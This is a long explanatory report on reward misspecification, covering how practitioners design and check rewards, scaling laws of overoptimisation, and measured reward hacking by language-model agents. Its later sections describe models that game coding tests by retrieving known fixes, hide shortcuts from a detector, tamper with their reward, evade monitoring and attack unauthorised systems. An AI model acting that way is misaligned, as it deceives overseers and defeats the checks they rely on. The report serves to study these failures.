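Restricting companies' access to data on their rivals' prices does not always lower prices. *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (Byrne, de Roos and colleagues, 2025) examines a petrol market where, after an antitrust settlement, one company lost access to detailed data on its rivals' prices and the others kept theirs. Competition weakened and margins rose. The paper's explanation is that a company that cannot see its rivals' prices cannot respond to them quickly, which in effect commits it to its own price. The same might not happen with rents, but the case is a reason to measure prices after restricting data.

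Different records would help to distinguish the possible causes:

| Possible cause | Records that would help to test it |
|---|---|
| Learned retaliation | The reward, its time horizon, and saved versions of the policy |
| Misjudged demand | Price experiments and the demand estimates drawn from them |
| A fixed matching or resetting rule | The code and each seller's settings |
| Shared private data | A list of the data that affects each client's prices |
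| Better forecasting | Forecasts and prices from before and after adoption |
| Decisions by managers | A log of changed settings and overridden prices |

Clark and Ershov recommend a census of petrol-pricing software, which would provide actual adoption dates instead of inferred ones and show whether competitors use the same product. They also suggest that regulators test algorithms in simulated markets. A regulator with saved versions of a policy could force a rival's price down for one period, as Calvano and colleagues did, and see whether the policy retaliated. It should also force the rival's price up, to check whether the policy reacts the same way to any unexpected price. Retraining the policy with a reward that excluded later profits would test more directly whether learned retaliation kept prices high. If prices then fell to the competitive level, learned retaliation would be a much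 more likely cause of the high prices than a fixed rule or a better forecast.

Companies would not have to publish their code for this. The Swedish authority obtained the exact dates on which stations switched to AI, and Friberg's report anonymizes the chains and vendors.

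## Do practitioners' safeguards work?

Regulators that test pricing algorithms see them only after a company has deployed them. Earlier checks on a reward happen inside the company, starting with the engineer who writes it. In a few small studies of people writing rewards, even experts often got easy problems wrong.

### How people write rewards

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 RL experts for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* and found that 92% had designed their most recent reward by trial and error, meaning they wrote a reward, trained a system on it and adjusted the reward based on the result. The researchers then watched 30 people from four US universities do this for about an hour each. All 30 had studied RL in depth or used it in research, and 17 were PhD students.

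Participants designed rewards for a simulated creature in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The creature was supposed to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible without hunger. It could not eat while thirsty, and thirst returned with a 10% chance at each step. Participants chose four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A correct answer was easy to write, because a reward of 1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise matched the goal exactly, and the available algorithms could learn from it. Nearly everyone added other incentives anyway, and 53% of participants submitted a reward whose best policy was not the best way to do the task.

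One participant gave a reward of −0.05 when the creature was both hungry and thirsty, 0.5 when it was only one of these, and 1 when it was neither. By a rough calculation from the game's rules, a creature that stays at the water and never eats earns about 0.45 per step. If the food is three steps away, going back and forth earns about 0.6. If it is nine steps away, thirst often forces the creature to turn back before it arrives, and the average drops to about 0.4, so the best policy is to stay at the water and never eat.

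Most participants (83%) ranked the four states from best to worst and assigned numbers to match. RL adds up rewards over time, so a mediocre state that lasts can be worth more than a good one that is hard to reach. Only 30% mentioned anything like this.

Designing a reward by trial and error also fits it to the algorithm used for testing. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 rewards by how well a learner did the real task after training on each one. When they changed only the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count, from 0.99 to 0.8, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.07. A company that changes its training method may therefore need to check its reward again. YouTube similarly found that a new model architecture shifted the balance between its objectives.

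The study covered only one toy problem. Commercial teams have more time and more colleagues, but no simple correct answer to fall back on.

Published research contains similar errors. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten in detail. All eight teams that described how they designed their rewards had used trial and error. Of the nine reward functions for which the comparison was possible, seven gave a higher total to a trip that ends in a crash halfway than to a car that stays parked.

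A reward can pass that test and still tolerate far too much risk. If a successful trip scores 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50, driving has the higher expected reward whenever the chance of success, p, satisfies

10p − 50(1 − p) > 0

or p > 5/6. If the trip is 10 kilometres long and crashes happen halfway, that allows one crash every 55 kilometres. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than the researchers' estimate for a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17. These were research projects, one of them about a racing video game, and a small crash penalty can help a beginner policy learn to move at all. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the policy improves. They also offer eight checks that need little or no training, such as comparing pairs of outcomes on which everyone agrees and looking for outcomes that the reward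 omits.

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned the comparison of outcomes into a score. An expert ranks several examples of behaviour, and the score measures how well the reward's ranking agrees. With no ties, it is

(P − Q) / (P + Q)

where P is the number of pairs that the reward and the expert put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. In the driving example, a policy that succeeds 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time has an expected reward of 4, so it beats staying parked. A sensible expert would disagree. If the reward and the expert agree on the other five of the six possible pairs, the score is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

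Eleven practitioners chose between ready-made rewards for the food-and-water game. They picked the better reward 65% of the time without the score and 93% of the time with it, when guessing would have given 50%. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave 11 practitioners the harder task of tuning the eight weights of a reward for a simulated lunar lander. Policies trained on rewards from the five people without the score landed on the target in 20% of attempts, compared with 63% for the six who had it. With groups this small, the size of the improvement is very uncertain. Even with the score, participants adjusted their weights 44 times on average.

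The score also depends on the expert's ranking. In the first study, the researchers generated the ranking from the game's true objective, which no company has. If the people ranking ChatGPT's answers enjoy flattery, a reward that favours flattery will score well.

Designers can also be wrong about the system. In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) describe a supervisor who confuses a safe switch with a dangerous one. Any reward that looks right to the supervisor leads the machine to press the dangerous switch. Cursor's first fault arose similarly, because discarding invalid tool calls looks like harmless data cleaning to someone who does not expect the model to learn to produce them.

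### Offline evaluation suites

An offline suite is a fixed set of test cases that a company runs before each launch. It costs little to run and is repeatable, but it can catch only the faults that its cases trigger. In Booth and colleagues' study, 83% of participants submitted a reward that worked when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47% submitted one that worked when they were in opposite corners. Many of the faulty rewards would have passed a suite that tested only adjacent corners.

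Adding the hardest test cases is not always the best way to find faults in a reward. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes simulations in which a self-driving car crashed on a nearly empty road with two other vehicles, although a standard measure of difficulty had rated such scenes easy. A method that searched for situations likely to expose faults in the current reward did better than choosing test cases at random or by difficulty.

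A test suite's scoring rule can itself be exploited. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) tests systems in which a language model writes a reward, trains a simulated robot on it and revises it. On the walking and crawling tasks for a humanoid robot, nine of 67 trained policies scored above 75% on the benchmark, but human raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote two policies by hand that hopped backwards or rocked in place, and these scored about as well. For coding models, *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) warns that similarity to a reference solution, a common substitute when the code can't be run, is not evidence that the code is correct.

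Companies that build training tasks for AI laboratories have the same difficulty. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, gathered views from 18 people at such companies and at AI developers. Respondents consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important sign of quality, and one founder said it took many rounds of checking to achieve. In one kind of reward hacking, a model working on an old version of a codebase looks up later versions that contain the answer. These are opinions from people who sell or buy the tasks, but they fit Anthropic's discovery of problems in more than a tenth of its environments.

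### A/B tests

An A/B test measures effects on real users, so it can reveal faults that no test suite was designed to find. One revealed a fault in version 12 of Meta's character chatbot because the test measured actual engagement, which the reward model only predicted. The A/B test of GPT-4o did not reveal the model's flattery because it measured much the same kind of approval as the new reward signal.

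In some markets, an ordinary A/B test would give misleading results because the two groups affect each other. If half of a city's ride requests went through a new dispatch system, both halves would still draw on the same drivers. Rawat describes how DiDi instead alternated between its old and new systems every three hours for two weeks in five cities. Driver income rose by 1.3% on average, weighted by the number of calls, but fell by 0.7% in one city. Alternating prevents the two systems from competing for drivers at the same moment, but it cannot show how drivers would behave after months under the new system, because every driver keeps switching between the two.

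### Guardrail metrics and long-run holdout groups

A guardrail metric can stop a change that improves the target measure but harms something else. In YouTube's test on the watch page, the site-wide satisfaction score in effect served as a guardrail.

A guardrail metric protects users only if the test is large enough to detect the harm. If a new notification policy raises the share of users who switch off notifications from 1.0% to 1.1%, a company would need about 163,000 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual significance level. With 10,000 in each group, it would miss the rise about nine times out of ten. "No significant change" in a guardrail metric may therefore mean only that the test was too small, and rarer harms require larger tests.

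Small losses can also accumulate over many launches. If each of 20 changes lowers retention by 0.2%, none may be detectable alone, but together they lower it by about 4%. A *long-run holdout group* is a small random set of users who keep the old version for months while everyone else gets the changes. Comparing this group with other users would reveal the combined loss, though not which changes caused it. The comparison also misses effects that reach both groups, such as changes in what publishers write to suit a new ranking.

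None of the companies described so far reports results from a long-run holdout, so the argument for using holdouts rests on statistical reasoning rather than evidence that they have caught faults.

### Expert testers

People who test a product by hand can notice problems that nobody thought to measure. OpenAI's testers did so with GPT-4o, but the company overruled them.

The robot benchmark gives some idea of when human judgement works. Two of the researchers watched videos and rated whether each robot had completed its task. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.83 with each other. The correlation between human ratings and the benchmark's score was 0.78 for simple manipulation tasks, such as pressing a button, but 0.36 for robots that assist patients and 0.26 for humanoid robots. A low correlation does not show whether the raters or the benchmark were wrong. The benchmark's main score clearly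 missed a problem in one case, where a robot that scored well at scratching a patient's itch had pressed on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, enough to cause severe pain. Force is also hard to see in a video, so a tester would need the sensor readings too.

The two raters agreed less on whether a movement looked natural (0.54). A company that asks testers whether a chatbot's tone is "slightly off" should expect similar disagreement, and needs to decide before the test how much would be enough to delay a launch.

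### Off-policy evaluation

Off-policy evaluation is attractive because it exposes no users to the new policy, but a simulation by Rawat shows how badly it can rank policies. A shop serves 40 customers in turn and offers each of them one of six discounts, from 0 to 25%. Customers compare their discount with the average of all those offered so far, so generous discounts now make later customers harder to please. If r is the average after t customers and d is the next discount, the new average is

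(t × r + d) / (t + 1)

Rawat compared six policies whose true values were known from the simulator, then estimated those values from three kinds of log, each with 500 sequences of customers. One log came from choosing discounts at random, one from a short-sighted policy that maximised immediate profit, and one from a mixture of seven past policies. Rawat used *fitted-Q evaluation*, in which a neural network learns from the log to predict a policy's total future reward. The table gives averages over ten repetitions for the random and mixed-policy logs.

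| Policy | True value | Estimate, random discounts | Estimate, varied past policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discount | 3.95 | 3.72 | 3.92 |
| Always 5% | 3.87 | 3.72 | 3.80 |
| Always 10% | 3.78 | 3.71 | 3.77 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 3.64 | 3.81 | 3.63 |
| Random discounts | 3.61 | 3.62 | 3.58 |
| Maximise immediate profit | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.66 |

With the random log, the average estimates ranked conservative Q-learning first and the short-sighted policy second, although it was the worst of the six. The rank correlation between estimated and true values was −0.04, so the estimates were useless for choosing a policy. The correlation was −0.33 with the short-sighted policy's log and 0.70 with the log from varied policies.

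Random discounts did badly because the average of 40 of them is nearly always close to 12.5%. The log contained many examples of every discount, but almost none of customers who were used to small discounts. A shop that stops discounting soon has only such customers. About 75% of the situations created by the no-discount policy had a lower average discount than 99% of those in the random log, so the network had to extrapolate. Randomisation makes an A/B test trustworthy, but randomising each action covers only the available choices, not the situations that arise when a policy keeps making the same choice.

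The log from varied policies contained the missing situations because some of those policies had kept discounts low for whole sequences. It also made the task easier than usual, since the past policies included versions of the three best candidates. A company evaluating a policy unlike any it has tried should not count on a correlation of 0.70.

Importance weights, which YouTube uses to correct its logs, did not solve the problem. For example, a policy might pick its favourite discount 75% of the time and each of the other five 5% of the time. In a log of random discounts, each discount had a probability of 1/6, so every match with the favourite multiplies a sequence's weight by 4.5 and every other choice multiplies it by 0.3. Replacing one other choice with a match makes the weight 15 times larger, so a sequence with ten matches counts 3,375 times as much as one of the same length with seven.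 For the no-discount policy, the 500 sequences carried about as much information as 1.5 equally weighted ones.

Off-policy evaluation estimates the reward as written, so even a perfect estimate would favour the policy that sends more notifications if the penalty for sending them were too low. LinkedIn's engineers reduced this risk by comparing visits, clicks and notifications separately.

### Conservative training

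Conservative methods protect against unexpected losses by penalizing actions that the logs do not cover. Rawat notes that an under-trained bidding system can lose millions within hours, which is one reason to train such systems offline, as Meta does. Tmall first trained its pricing policies on past decisions made by human specialists and older rules.

This caution also limits the gains. In the pricing simulation, the policy trained by conservative Q-learning improved on the short-sighted policy by 0.03, whereas offering no discounts would have improved on it by 0.34.

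Conservative training addresses errors in predicting the reward, so it does not fix a reward that is misspecified. If the logs contain many examples of users clicking on excessive notifications, there is good evidence that sending these notifications earns reward, and conservative training will not discourage the system from sending them.

### Hard constraints with a fallback

A constraint rules out an action no matter how much reward it would earn. In the two cooling trials, constraints made it safe to reward only energy savings, with the old controller as a backup.

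The method needs a measurable limit and a reliable sensor. Water temperature is easy to limit, but OpenAI had no measure of flattery and no established threshold for it. The older rule must also be acceptable, since returning to it also restores its faults.

### Monitoring and rollback

Monitoring after launch is the last chance to catch a fault, and its value depends on what the company watches and how quickly it can act.

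A rollback works only if the earlier version was sound, and the GPT-4o version that OpenAI restored was itself too sycophantic. A rollback also cannot undo effects that have spread beyond the model, such as the mentions of goblins in later training data or the harsher posts that political parties wrote to suit Facebook's ranking.

### Automated detection

Human reviewers cannot read every training episode, so developers increasingly use software to look for reward hacking. In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) built six detectors and tested them on 2,156 episodes that three experts had labelled. Most of the episodes came from games and simulated robots. The detectors found 81.7% of the hacks, and 78.4% of the episodes they flagged were real hacks. Elsewhere, the paper describes the same 2,156 episodes as free of hacking,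 which is hard to reconcile with these results.

Two of the most relevant detectors compare the reward with the true objective and raise an alarm when they diverge. Researchers can define that objective in a game, but a company that could measure its true objective so easily would probably have used it as the reward. The studies of applications, including a recommender, were simulations.

False alarms would also be a greater problem in a product where hacking is rare. If a detector finds 81.7% of hacks and wrongly flags 5% of ordinary episodes, 80% of its alarms are correct when one episode in five is a hack, but only 14% are correct when one in a hundred is. Reviewers may start to ignore alarms that are usually wrong. Anthropic's reviewers did dismiss some real warnings, but the company has not said how many false alarms they usually saw.

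Using a detector's output as a penalty can train a model to evade the detector, as Google found when its model stopped mentioning its shortcuts. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) concludes that making tests harder to exploit generally reduces hacking, but that nobody has found a remedy that keeps working as models become more capable.

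### What caught the documented faults

The table brings together the cases with enough detail to compare, including Facebook's hand-weighted ranker.

| Case | Safeguards in place | What missed it or failed to stop it | What caught it | Time taken | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | Offline suites, A/B test, expert testers | Suites and A/B test; OpenAI overruled the testers | Feedback after launch | About 3 days | Symptom first (new instructions), then rollback; reward changed for GPT-5 |
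| ChatGPT's goblins | Counts of verbal habits | OpenAI saw the first rise but did not act | Staff and users, then an audit of the reward | About 4 months to the repair | Reward removed and data filtered; written ban (symptom) for GPT-5.5 in Codex |
| Composer's broken tool calls | Offline suite, monitoring | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Reward |
| Composer's unnecessary questions | Offline suite, monitoring | Not reported | Monitoring of how often it edited code | Not reported | Reward |
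| Composer 2.5's recovered code | AI agents monitoring training | The tests that set the reward | The AI agents | Not reported | Not reported |
| Meta AI's goodbyes | Helpfulness and safety terms in the reward | Both terms | Comparison of three reward weights | Limited test | Reward (moderate weight) |
| Meta's character chatbot, version 12 | Reward-model scores, A/B test | Reward-model scores on users' prompts | A/B test | 7 days | Limit on reward-model scores, new data and instructions to raters |
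| Google's hidden shortcuts | Penalty for shortcuts | The penalty, which also covered the reasoning | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported; small run outside production |
| Anthropic's faulty environments | Automated monitors, human review | Human reviewers dismissed the warnings | A wider review | Not reported | Not reported |
| Facebook's points for interaction | A/B tests, demotion of harmful posts | Business measures in the tests; some demotions | User survey, publishers and internal research | About 6 months to notice, 2 years to the first repair | Formula, in part |

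A check that uses the same proxy as the reward tends to miss the faults that the reward misses. GPT-4o's A/B test and Facebook's business measures both gave higher scores for the reactions that the systems were designed to produce. When the table lists how a fault was caught, the evidence was usually of a different kind, such as how often Composer edited code or how it had arrived at a solution.

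Some companies had warnings of the problem before they acted. OpenAI's came from its testers and its first count of goblins, Anthropic's from its monitors, and Facebook's from its researchers. Another metric would have helped in these cases only if somebody had been willing to delay a launch or accept lower engagement because of it.

The table cannot show which safeguard works best, because many entries are missing and the companies chose most of the cases. It also cannot show how often safeguards succeed. Faults caught before launch may be less likely to become public than faults users notice, which makes safeguards look less effective, while faults nobody notices are left out, which makes safeguards look more effective. For example, if a company's checks stop 90 faults and users notice another 10, the true success rate is 90%. If the public learns about 2 of the 90 and 4 of the 10, the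 rate appears to be a third. If another 200 faults reached users and nobody noticed them, the true rate would be 30%, but the public record would still show a third.

Companies could measure how often their usual checks catch reward faults by planting known faults in test versions and counting how many are caught. YouTube's engineers came close to this when they deliberately removed a term from their reward, as did Meta's when they raised the weight on hearts, but each team tested only one fault and knew what to look for.

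## Does the problem grow with capability? Controlled experiments

A company that releases a stronger model usually also changes the reward, the training data and the product, so deployed cases cannot show how capability alone changes the effects of a faulty reward. Experiments can hold the reward fixed, but scale can mean several things in them. LinkedIn could use the same notification reward to train a larger network, which would be a more capable learner. It could train the same network for longer, which would increase optimisation against that reward. Or it could apply the finished policy to ten times as many people, which would also increase contact with other systems. A fault may get worse with one kind of scale but not another.

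### A more capable learner

Pan and colleagues trained agents on each of their nine faulty rewards in four simulated environments, which covered road traffic, pandemic restrictions, insulin doses for a patient with diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They varied the number of parameters in the agents' networks by a factor of between 100 and 10,000, and scored every agent on both the faulty reward and the true objective. For five of the nine rewards, larger networks tended to earn more of the faulty reward but do worse on the true objective. In four of those five cases, the true score dropped sharply once the networks passed a certain size.

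One of the sudden drops came from rewarding average speed instead of short journeys. Small networks learned to merge a car onto a motorway, which slowed the other traffic slightly, while larger ones learned to stop the car on the slip road. In an example with invented numbers, 20 cars are driving along an 1,800-metre stretch and one is waiting to join. If it merges, the others travel at 18 metres per second and it averages 15, for a mean speed of 17.9. If it waits, the others travel at 20 and the mean rises to 19.0. But if it is still waiting after ten minutes, the mean journey time has reached 114 seconds, compared with 101 if it had merged.

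The drop is less clearly a failure in some of the other cases. In the diabetes simulation, larger networks lowered the patient's health risk but used more insulin, and the "true" objective was the cost of treatment. A patient with good insurance might prefer the larger network. Size helped in Riverraid, where agents rewarded for surviving while shooting as little as possible flew better and earned higher game scores as the networks grew.

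Pan and colleagues also varied capability without changing network size. When they let the traffic agent control acceleration more finely, the faulty reward stayed about the same while the true score fell, so a company monitoring only the reward would have missed the decline. In the pandemic simulation, more accurate information about infections slightly lowered the true score. With a Riverraid reward that put too little weight on smooth movement, longer training raised the true score at first and then lowered it. The Riverraid test really varied the amount of optimisation, and its reward was one of the four that did no harm as networks grew.

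Checking that a reward correlates with the true objective would not have caught most of these faults, because the correlation was usually positive even for the trained agents that did badly. The researchers also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with a trusted policy's. Each of their three detectors scored below 60% on at least one task, compared with 50% for guessing.

### More optimisation against one reward

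Language models allow a more precise test of over-optimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of people, whose preferences are expensive to collect repeatedly. The large model labelled pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised a language model against a small reward model and used the large one to measure the true score.

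They optimised in two ways. One was RL. The other was *best-of-n* sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the small reward model picks one. They measured how far the answers had moved from the starting model's by

d = √KL

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability and grows as their probabilities diverge. The true score R followed these curves:

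R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for RL

Here log is the natural logarithm, α sets the early gain, and β sets how fast further optimisation erodes that gain. Both α and β depend on the reward model and the method.

For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, and the true score peaks at d = α/(2β), where d is the square root of the KL divergence. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, which requires sampling about 147 answers.

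| Answers to choose from | Distance d | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Picking the answer that the small reward model scores highest gives a worse result with 60,000 answers than with ten, although the top score can only rise as answers are added. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it predicted the results for 60,000 well. The RL curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), which is about 2.7 if α = 1 and β = 0.5.

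One example is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten answers, a small reward model scored "A sponge" highest. Among 100, it gave its highest score, 0.90, to a muddled sentence about a tornado, compared with 0.23 for the sponge. The large model, whose score the experiments treat as the "true" one, gave the tornado answer −0.34 and the sponge 0.48. But it scored an answer about a pothole higher still, at 0.55, so the "true" score is itself a proxy that can favor odd answers.

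The experiment also varied the size of the language model being trained. Unlike in Pan's study, the more capable model did not exploit the reward more. A model with 6 billion parameters started with better answers than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from training, but its true score peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between the small reward model's score and the true score was nearly the same. Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes, though, and they warned that the curves may break down for models able to manipulate a reward model deliberately.

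Larger reward models raised the true score that training could reach, but those models shared one design and were trained on the same data. Size is a poor predictor of a reward model's quality when designs differ. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight public reward models on pairs of good and reward-hacking answers. A 20-billion-parameter model did worse than several much smaller ones on most types of hack.

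More preference data helps too, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the limit on KL. Once K passes about log M, moving further from the starting model brings no more benefit and risks doing harm. Going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises log M from 9.2 to 13.8, so a hundred times as much data raises the maximum gain by only about 22%. In their experiments, with a 70-billion-parameter model in place of people, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

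Dropping the separate reward model does not avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao's RL curve also fits methods that train a language model directly on comparisons. In those experiments, smaller models relied more on crude features such as answer length, so less capable learners can be worse in this respect.

Companies can retrain the reward model during training. If α and β stay the same after each update and the distances add up, Gao's formula gives a gain of βd log k from splitting the training into k stages. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, a single run to d = 5 has a true score of 0.98, while two stages of 2.5, with the reward model retrained between them, have a total of 2.71. This supports short cycles like Cursor's, but it assumes that the new labels reflect what people want, and thumbs-up clicks on flattering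 answers would not meet that condition.

### When a reward cannot be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when it is safe to optimise a proxy however the training happens to go. They call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

where J is the total reward a policy can expect. If no such pair exists, raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

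In one example, a cleaning robot earns 1 for each room it cleans, but its owner values a clean attic at 1, a clean bedroom at 1.5 and a clean kitchen at 2. Rewarding every room equally is harmless if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the robot would still rather clean the attic and bedroom, which are worth 2.5 together, than the kitchen alone.

Even the harmless version becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. A robot that always cleans the attic and cleans the bedroom one time in ten gets an average proxy reward of 1.1, compared with 1 for always cleaning the kitchen. But the first policy is worth only 1.15 to the owner, while the second is worth 2. Skalse and colleagues prove a general result for environments with a finite number of situations and actions. If every randomised policy is allowed, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies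 exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy and so gives no guidance. But for any finite set of policies, there is at least one unhackable pair of rewards that rank the policies differently and both give some guidance.

The theorem proves that a bad pair of policies exists, but it doesn't show that training will move from the better one to the worse, or measure the damage if it does. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a less strict definition, under which a policy hacks its reward only if the true outcome is worse than under an existing baseline policy. By that definition, the robot that skips the kitchen is hacking its reward only if the old robot did better. The theorem is indirectly relevant to capability, because a more capable learner can reach more policies and so has more chances to find a bad one. Restricting a learner to a few choices,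 as Pinterest does with its bidder, makes a safe proxy possible but does not guarantee that the company has picked one.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) studies rewards that leave out something people value. In its model, people want more of several attributes of the world, but limited resources force trade-offs. The reward covers only some of these attributes, and the system keeps increasing the reward as far as the limits allow.

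They illustrate this with a recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue (A), quality of engagement (B), diversity (C) and community well-being (D). Total value is A + B + C + D, and limited attention means A² + B² + C² + D² cannot exceed 100. The reward covers only A and B. The path below is invented, but it obeys their constraint, and no attribute can fall below zero.

| Stage | A and B, each | C and D, each | Reward (A + B) | Total value |
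|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partly optimised | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Fully optimised | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimisation helps at first because the system began with too little revenue and engagement. It then takes resources from diversity and well-being until there are none left to take. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. The eventual loss can be arbitrarily large if the omitted attributes can fall far enough and no amount of the rewarded ones can compensate.

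This result concerns increasing optimisation against one reward, and it depends on optimisation continuing to the end. Meta's bidder, which only adjusts an older formula, stops far short of that. The result also depends on the assumption of a trade-off. A recommender that found videos both more profitable and better for viewers would harm nobody by promoting them. The researchers show that changing the reward at intervals, as conditions change, can in theory avoid the loss.

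### Training on rewards known to be hackable

Anthropic has run experiments closer to commercial practice. According to Rogero, a study the company published in November 2025 found that a model that learned to hack its rewards in production coding environments also became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. It worked better to tell the model during training that hacking was acceptable, so that it did not learn to break rules when it hacked. Nobody fully understands why this works, and later research has found gaps in the method.

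Anthropic repeated the exercise on a larger scale in 2026. *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, by Richard Qi and colleagues, describes training a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments known to be hackable. In simulated cybersecurity tests, the model attacked systems it had no permission to touch. It also tampered with its own reward and tried to evade monitoring. The checkpoint from before this training never made an unauthorised attack. The trained model appeared well behaved when no grader was present, and the researchers found no sabotage of research this time. They warn that ordinary behavioural tests would have shown little sign of a problem.

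Both studies measure the effect of more training on faulty rewards rather than of greater capability, since neither result depends on comparing models of different ability. They are good evidence that hacking can spread to other misbehaviour. It is harder to infer how often this happens in normal training, because Anthropic chose the environments for their flaws. Comparing the trained model with its starting checkpoint also cannot separate the effect of hackable rewards from the effect of a large amount of RL. Training an identical model on repaired versions of the same 80 environments would separate the two.

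Models do not always learn to hack when researchers try to make them. In *Investigating reward hacking*, EleutherAI, a nonprofit research laboratory, describes about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of deliberate weakness in their tests. The laboratory used RL to train models from Alibaba's Qwen 3 family on these problems and tried many variations. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless they were instructed to look for hacks. Some of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts at a solution whose bugs the weak tests missed.

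EleutherAI then fine-tuned models on examples of 13 kinds of hack and tested them on the other 13.

| Model | Hacks found when asked to look | Hacks when not asked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3, 32 billion parameters | about 35% | under 5% |
| GPT-OSS, 20 billion parameters | about 35% | about 25% |

The two models were equally able to hack, but the smaller one was at least five times as likely to do it unprompted. A capability score alone would not predict that difference.

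*Countdown-Code* (2026), another experiment with small open models, did produce hacking through RL, including in an 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model, though other models did not hack. Some of its models had been fine-tuned before RL, which may help explain the contrast with EleutherAI's results. Hacking began at about the time the true reward stopped rising or started to fall. This fits the overoptimisation curves and suggests that models start hacking once legitimate improvement becomes difficult. The hacking carried over to harder programming problems, but at a lower rate.

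### Hacking rates across model generations

Evaluators have also compared successive commercial models on the same tests. These comparisons are weaker evidence than experiments because developers change not only capability between models but also training methods, data and safeguards. For *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026), Luo, Luu and colleagues at the data company Scale AI examined 3,810 successful attempts at tasks for AI agents. They counted a hack only if they found evidence that the model had deliberately used an illegitimate method that affected its score. The table shows the results for SWE-Bench Pro, a set of real programming problems.

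| Developer | Model | Passed tasks compared | Share with a confirmed hack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

Hacking rose steeply and then nearly vanished in the newest models. In most hacks, the model found a reference solution that the test's designers had left within reach. The hacking rate counts only problems that a model passes, so a problem drops out if the model stops hacking and can't solve it. This explains little of the decline, because the rate still fell from 67% to 11% on the 36 tasks that both Fable models passed. Luo and colleagues don't attribute the decline to better alignment, because the test runs differed in whether models could reach the internet or the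 code's history, and some models may have had less opportunity to copy answers.

Opportunity also explains much of the variation between tests. Luo and colleagues cite *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI's o3 hacked in 30.4% of attempts on one set of tasks and 0.7% on another, possibly because the model could see how the first set was scored. In one METR test that Rogero reproduces, a model hacked 80% of the time by default. Asking the model to use only the methods the designer intended raised the rate to 95%, and asking it not to reward hack lowered the rate to 70%.

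The record for Claude models shows how misleading it would be to string results from different tests into a trend.

- Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, found no hacks by Claude Opus 4.5, which also had a high success rate of 88.5%. The worst of the models tested, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, hacked in 13.9% of cases.
- Rogero quotes a METR finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80% of attempts at an early version of a different test.
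- Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, an audit for Cursor, reports that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8 Max's successful solutions on SWE-Bench Pro came from retrieving a known fix. Scores fell sharply when Cursor closed off access to the fixes.
- *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 as a baseline on 20 tasks and concluded that recent Claude models no longer had the problem.

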